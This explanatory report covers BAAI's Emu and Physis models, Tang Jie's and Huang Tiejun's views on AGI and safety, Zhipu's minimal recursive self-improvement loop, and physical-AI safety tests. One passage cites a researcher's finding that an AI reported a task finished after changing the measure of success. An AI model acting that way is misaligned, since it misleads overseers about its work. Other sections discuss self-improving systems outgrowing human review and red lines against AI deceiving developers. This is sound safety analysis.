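Emu3 was the only one of the 14 video systems compared on VBench that did not use diffusion. It came fifth with 80.96 points, behind systems including Gen-3 (82.32) and Kling (81.85). Its videos had the most movement, but it was the worst at showing a person performing the requested action. It could also predict up to eight more seconds of video from a two-second clip. BAAI's later interest in world models builds on this ability.

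*Nature* published the research in January 2026. 雷峰网 called it the first work on large models led by a Chinese research institution to appear in the journal. According to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, the published study suggested that next-token prediction may offer one framework for text, images and video. The results support this claim, which is more cautious than the preprint's subtitle.

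### Emu3.5 and the return of diffusion

In *Emu3.5* (2025), BAAI's team scaled the method up to 34.1 billion parameters and about 13 trillion tokens. Most of the data came from 63 million internet videos, roughly 790 years of footage. The team took a frame every few seconds and placed it beside the words spoken at that moment, so the model could learn from long sequences of events. They trained the model with FlagScale, BAAI's own shared software.

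A new tokenizer used blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512-by-512-pixel image took 1,024 tokens, a quarter as many as before. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image still needed 4,096 predictions in a row, which was slow. The team then adapted the finished model to start with a full set of noisy image tokens and correct them all together over several rounds. This made image generation about 20 times faster. However, the weights BAAI released to the public did not include the faster method, and BAAI warned on the *Emu3.5* Hugging Face page that an image could take several minutes.

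Correcting noisy tokens in parallel is itself a form of diffusion. The team also offered an optional diffusion network, built on Stable Diffusion 3.5, to sharpen pictures, and relied on another, built on the Chinese video model Wan2.2, to produce continuous video. The model still learned through next-token prediction, which was the central idea. But the Emu3 paper had claimed that it could do without diffusion "entirely", and the team ended up using diffusion for speed and smooth video.

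Emu3.5 was competitive with the best image generators of autumn 2025. On the English part of OneIG, a test that includes accuracy, style and legible text, it scored 0.564, against 0.550 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana. On the Chinese part it scored 0.529, well ahead of Google's model but behind Alibaba's Qwen-Image, which scored 0.548. It also led two image-editing tests scored by OpenAI models.

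These comparisons quickly became outdated. Emu3 had matched DALL-E 3 in 2024, but in the Emu3.5 paper DALL-E 3 scored about 75 on the short prompts of a test called TIIF, while Emu3.5 and OpenAI's newer GPT Image 1 both scored about 89. Google then released a stronger successor to Nano Banana in November 2025, within weeks of Emu3.5. The scores are good evidence that BAAI had caught up with the leading companies at one point, but they are too old to show reliably where Emu stands at the end of 2026.

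### Physis and the argument over world models

CGTN (2026) reported that BAAI presented Physis-v0.1 on 12 June 2026 and described it as the world's first general world foundation model. Chen Boyuan, a 22-year-old researcher from Peking University, leads the team. He has also founded a company, combining roles much as Tang did. The model's training data include physical laws and scientific data as well as video.

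Physis is BAAI's attempt at what Wang Zhongyuan considers a true world model, one that predicts the next physical state. 魏 (2026), in *2026智源大会｜AI下一站*, an interview for Beijing Business Today, quotes his example of a video generator that will show pigs flying beside an aeroplane. Such a system has learned from both science-fiction films and real footage, and nobody trained it to tell them apart. Wang said that even the top-ranked world models were not yet true ones. BAAI sorts existing world models into four types.

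| Type | What it works with | Examples | BAAI's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-centred | The next word | Models that link vision to language or robot actions | Learns descriptions, without the physical consequences |
| Pixel-centred | The next video frame | Sora, Seedance | Learns how the world looks |
| 3D-centred | The shape of a scene | World Labs' Marble | Shape is not physical state |
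| Centred on visual representations | A compressed summary of what a camera sees | Yann LeCun's JEPA models | The summary need not change as physics requires |

The objection to video generators is reasonable, since a convincing picture of a falling glass can be generated without information about its weight. But BAAI's own position is weaker than the table suggests. Wang's preferred route, a possible fifth type, would combine the first and last types by compressing every kind of data into one shared representation. The complaint about JEPA could also apply to that representation, unless the physical training data prevent it. Wang admitted that BAAI had "not fully" worked out this route.

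BAAI has also used the term loosely before. 雷峰网's report on the June conference called Emu3 and Emu3.5 the first native multimodal world models, while the director was telling reporters that no leading model yet deserved the name. "First general world foundation model" is therefore best read as what BAAI hopes Physis will become.

Wang said the field lacked a proper test because most existing ones focus on the quality of generated video. BAAI planned to publish its own test in the second half of 2026, and had begun collecting examples of people opening refrigerators, washing machines and microwaves with different kinds of door control. BAAI would again be evaluating its own models with a test it had designed, but outsiders can check the answers because a prediction about how a microwave door opens is either right or wrong.

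## What have these leaders said about AGI and safety, and what have they done about it?

BAAI's leaders disagree about whether AGI already exists, mostly because they define it differently. Tang Jie has the strictest definition and thinks AGI is still to come. Huang Tiejun thinks it has already arrived in one sense of the term. Wang Zhongyuan thinks that it has probably arrived on computers but that robots are a long way from it.

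### Tang Jie's definition and plan

When BAAI launched WuDao 2.0 in June 2021, Tang said the aim was to make machines think like humans and pass the Turing test, Global Times reported. A machine passes if a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person. Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chairman at the time, said large models and immense computing power together offered a plausible route to AGI.

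Tang has since set a much harder target. In his letter to Zhipu's staff of 11 July 2026, he defined AGI as the sum of all human intelligence and wrote that the only test was whether a system could produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. This would be a poor test for deciding when to start being careful, because an AI could put millions of people out of work or help someone build a weapon without passing it.

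Tang expects progress to come from models that can plan and carry out tasks lasting weeks, months or even years. He also expects it to come from groups of agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps), which he thinks will work around the clock and eventually run whole companies. He thinks the hardest step will be for models to train their own successors, including writing the code and producing the data. Beyond that, he expects self-awareness, emotion, consciousness and finally superintelligence.

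He also cited a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, which argues that superintelligence could come from the number of AGI copies alone, even if no single model surpassed a person. If the number of copies the world can run grew tenfold a year, it would reach 100 million in five years, which implies a start of only 1,000 copies.

Tang promised to invest in four areas, and said safety was the one he most wanted to emphasise. He said Zhipu would build ethics, social norms and Chinese law into the model's values instead of adding filters afterwards. It would also put resources on the scale of ten billion (he did not name the currency) into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. He wrote that work on getting superintelligence to act on human values had to advance together with superintelligence itself.

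If Tang meant yuan, the sum is more than twice what Zhipu raised in its Hong Kong listing. He did not say what finding would make Zhipu delay a model, although the company had already promised to decide this. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose signatories agreed to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

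Another part of the letter is in tension with the promise on safety. Tang wants to let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that its evolution is no longer constrained by the physical limits of human engineers. Those limits also give people time to notice mistakes. Interpretability would have to improve quickly to make up for losing that time, and the letter includes no plan for what to do if it doesn't.

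### Does openness make AI safer?

Tang argued in the same letter that real safety comes from many people building, sharing and supervising AI in the open, rather than from barriers. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, change and sell the model.

He is partly right. Outside researchers need a model's parameters to study its internals, so the interpretability work he wants to fund would benefit from open models. With a closed model, they depend on whatever access the company gives them.

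But being able to inspect a model does not give anyone control over how other people use it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw a faulty version. It can do none of this once strangers have copies. Tang's own example of a long task, a model that searches software tirelessly for flaws, shows the problem. Attackers would find such a model as useful as defenders would, and they may need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all.

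Building values into the model suits open release better than filters do, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the filter, while built-in values are part of every copy. But further training can still weaken those values, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch.

Openness is therefore better for finding hidden faults than for preventing deliberate misuse. For the most capable models, it would be safer to give outside researchers access first and release the parameters only after testing for dangerous abilities, though Tang did not propose this.

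Tang also seems to have understood safety as protection against being cut off. He wrote that a few rules should not be able to take frontier AI away at any moment, an understandable worry for a Chinese company under American export controls. His own government may impose the next such rule. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, pointed out that Tang wrote shortly after Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limiting overseas access to China's most advanced open models.

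### The "smallest loop" of self-improvement

On 17 September 2026 Tang announced that Zhipu had achieved a minimal form of recursive self-improvement. The company was moving its model GLM-5.3-Flash onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, and an AI agent helped tune the software that runs the model. Within two weeks of first running on the chips, the system was handling all the model's live traffic. Its throughput had risen 3.2 times, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026).

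The agent ran on a different model, GLM-5.3, so one model was speeding up another. Reports differ on how much the agent did. The business news service Yicai said it did most of the work, while 爱范儿 said it analysed bottlenecks, suggested improvements and made some of the code changes.

Tang thought the most important lesson was about feedback. A 20% fall in throughput reveals a problem but not its location, and a full test takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore gave the agent quick, local checks of whether a calculation was correct, where the time was going and which option was faster under which conditions. In one example from 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), the agent found why the system was not moving data and computing at the same time, and the repair cut the overhead of moving data from over 30% to under 1%. If those figures are shares of total running time, the repair made the affected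 part of the system about 1.4 times faster.

People still set the goals, built the feedback and reviewed every high-risk change. Tang said that full recursive self-improvement remained far off.

Whether a loop like this accelerates depends on how the gains change from round to round. If every round multiplied throughput by 3.2, five rounds would multiply it by about 336. If each round's gain were only the square root of the one before (3.2, then 1.8, then 1.3), the total could never exceed 3.2², or about 10, however many rounds followed. Something like the second pattern is more likely here, because the agent started with a rough first version and brought it close to the efficiency that Nvidia's chips already reach, so there is less waste left to remove.

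In July 2026, before Tang's announcement, an essay in China's Economic Observer set a stricter standard for full self-improvement. It argued that a system must find its own weaknesses, propose and make changes, pass an independent evaluation and need less human help each time. It concluded that every public case so far was partial. Zhipu's result is also partial by that standard, because one round of tuning cannot show that a system needs less human help each time.

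The essay also proposed five levels of regulation. The second level covers tuning a system towards a fixed goal, which is roughly what Zhipu's agent did, and would require developers to isolate the system and keep logs. A system that does most of the research itself would need a special licence and continuous audits. The top level would ban unsupervised development of full self-improvement.

Zhipu plans to do much more than tuning. 凤凰网 reported that, a week before Tang's post, the company had raised 33.5 billion yuan and assigned 60% of it, about 20 billion, to self-improvement. The next GLM model will train in environments that the previous one built. Agents will try out tasks, write the programs that check the answers and judge whether each task can be solved. The Economic Observer essay recommended separating jobs like these so that no single system controls the whole loop.

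Ma Xingjun, a safety researcher at Fudan University, told the news site The Paper in September that in his research on self-improvement, an AI sometimes reported that it had finished a task when it had actually changed the measure of success. Zhipu plans to have people check samples of its new training data, which should catch some of this. But Ma also warned that code and reports can become too complex for people to review, leaving them to ask the AI whether its own work is sound. Still, he considers talk of an AI apocalypse exaggerated.

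By November, Tang was calling self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. That month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, also warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The same post suggests that Chinese AI companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. Tang is an exception, since his July letter treats superintelligence as the end goal.

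### Huang Tiejun: build first, explain later

Huang, now BAAI's chairman, said in a 2026 interview translated by Geopolitechs that the path to AGI had been found. He meant next-token prediction with the Transformer, a network design that calculates how strongly each token in a sequence relates to every other. He argued that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future, so training a model to predict makes it intelligent without anyone designing the intelligence. He also thinks that any kind of data can become tokens, and that although companies may be running out of text, measurements of molecules and materials can supply endless new data.

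Calling the path "found" is fair for language but premature for the physical world. Huang offered Emu3 as evidence that the approach extends beyond language, including a version that controlled a robot arm as well as specialised models did on CALVIN, a test of long sequences of actions. But he also said that the extension to all data was "still just our belief".

Huang gave two definitions of AGI. He believes AGI already exists if it means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do. If it requires self-awareness, he thinks it has not arrived, or at least that the question is open.

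When the interviewer asked whether people must first understand how the models work, Huang called this "a typical bookish mindset". He said the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a mature theory of flight, and that future researchers will explain AI. The comparison is a good answer to people who deny that the models are intelligent, but it is less reassuring about safety. Early aircraft crashed often, and flying became safe only after engineers learned why. A crash also harmed few people beyond those on board, whereas copies of one faulty model can run in millions of places at once.

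Huang used to put more weight on understanding. In 2021 he, Gao Wen and several colleagues published a paper on technical responses to the risks of AGI. They listed the main sources of danger as models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people could not control. He may still hold these views, since he described understanding as desirable, though not a precondition. But he did not discuss AGI's dangers in the 2026 interview, and the interviewer did not ask about them.

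### Wang Zhongyuan and safety in the physical world

Wang once thought AGI was 40 or 50 years away. He told 贝壳财经 that ChatGPT had changed his mind, and that in 2023 he began to think AGI might take four or five years. In the interview, published on 30 November 2026, he said that what large models could do in programming, mathematics and science was already AGI.

He was talking about the digital world. In the physical world, he said, no robot can yet pass the coffee test, which usually means going into an unfamiliar kitchen and making a cup of coffee. People are more careful with an open cup of coffee than with a capped bottle of water because they can foresee what a spill would do. Robots cannot yet do this reliably. Wang also worries about irreversible harm, such as a robot bringing an elderly person scalding water.

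The first results from BAAI's new physical-AI tests, reported by the technology site 智东西, partly support Wang's distinction. On reasoning questions about physical situations, the 30 models averaged 83.8 points for scientific understanding but only 37.8 for short-term memory. In tests on real robots, the best of ten models scored 66.56. But Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon came first overall on the reasoning questions, with 75 points, while RynnBrain, a specialised robot model, came 18th with 49.5. Progress in digital AI evidently carries over to at least part of the physical problem, so the gap could close faster than Wang expects.

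In the interview, Wang promised that BAAI would release safety tests for physical AI the following month. BAAI released them with a white paper on 24 November, six days before the interview was published. The test set, Embodied-SafeWorld, covers nine types of risk with 21,600 test cases, according to 东方财富网's *智源推出REAL平台，构建物理AI真实智能“标尺”* (2026).

Li Chaozhuo, who heads BAAI's centre for trustworthy AI, explained the idea behind the tests to an audience that day. Earlier work on robot safety dealt mainly with the machine itself, for example whether it collided with things or lost its grip. Beijing Business Today quoted him as arguing that a robot can avoid all these faults and still hurt someone. BAAI therefore judges whether the result of an action harms people.

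China Central Television showed how a test works. A large model writes a difficult instruction. The model under test reasons about it and generates a video of the action it would take, and then people and other models score the result. One instruction was to lay a lamp's power cord across a lit candle. One robot model did not move, while another scored zero after picking up the cord and placing it exactly as instructed.

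The test is useful because a robot that is better at following orders can do more damage when given a bad order. But a robot that never moved would also pass the candle test, so developers need to read the safety score alongside a measure of how well the robot does harmless jobs. A generated video shows what a model would try to do, but not what a real arm would do if it slipped.

BAAI tested four kinds of model for safety, including world models and general language models, according to 网易智能's *智源推出REAL物理AI开放创新平台* (2026). The four leaderboards it announced that day ranked world models, reasoning, and robot handling in simulation and on real machines, but none was dedicated to safety. A public safety ranking would put more pressure on robot makers.

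### FlagSafe and the Beijing red lines

BAAI's main safety project for language models is FlagSafe, a platform it launched in May 2026. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists the partners as Peking University, Beihang University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The platform brings together research on attacking models to find their weaknesses, defending them, and examining their internal workings. BAAI's chairman is content to leave explanations of how models work for later, but BAAI is supporting the search for them through this last kind of research. China Science Daily reported that BAAI also showed an agent for protection against biological threats at its June conference.

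Two years earlier, in March 2024, BAAI had co-hosted the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The participants agreed on a statement of red lines that no AI system should cross, including seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving its own developers. The signatories included Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI; Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive; and the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

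In another red line, the signatories agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Zhipu appears to have followed this in its September project, since engineers chose the goal and reviewed the risky changes. The self-training system in Tang's July letter would be harder to reconcile with it, because Zhipu could keep human approval at every stage, but the system is meant to need as little human assistance as possible.
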